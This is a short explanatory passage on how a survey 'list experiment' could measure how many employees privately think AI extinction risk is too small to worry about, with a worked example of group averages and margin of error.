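Employees who don't trust a promise of anonymity could take part in a "list experiment", which survey researchers use to measure sensitive opinions. Half the staff, chosen at random, see four harmless statements. The other half see the same four and a fifth, that the risk of human extinction from AI is too small to worry about. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so usually nobody can tell what a particular person thinks of the fifth. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of staff agree with the fifth statement. With 500 people in each half, the margin of error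 would be roughly 12 percentage points, so the method could detect a large group of hidden sceptics but could easily miss a small one.
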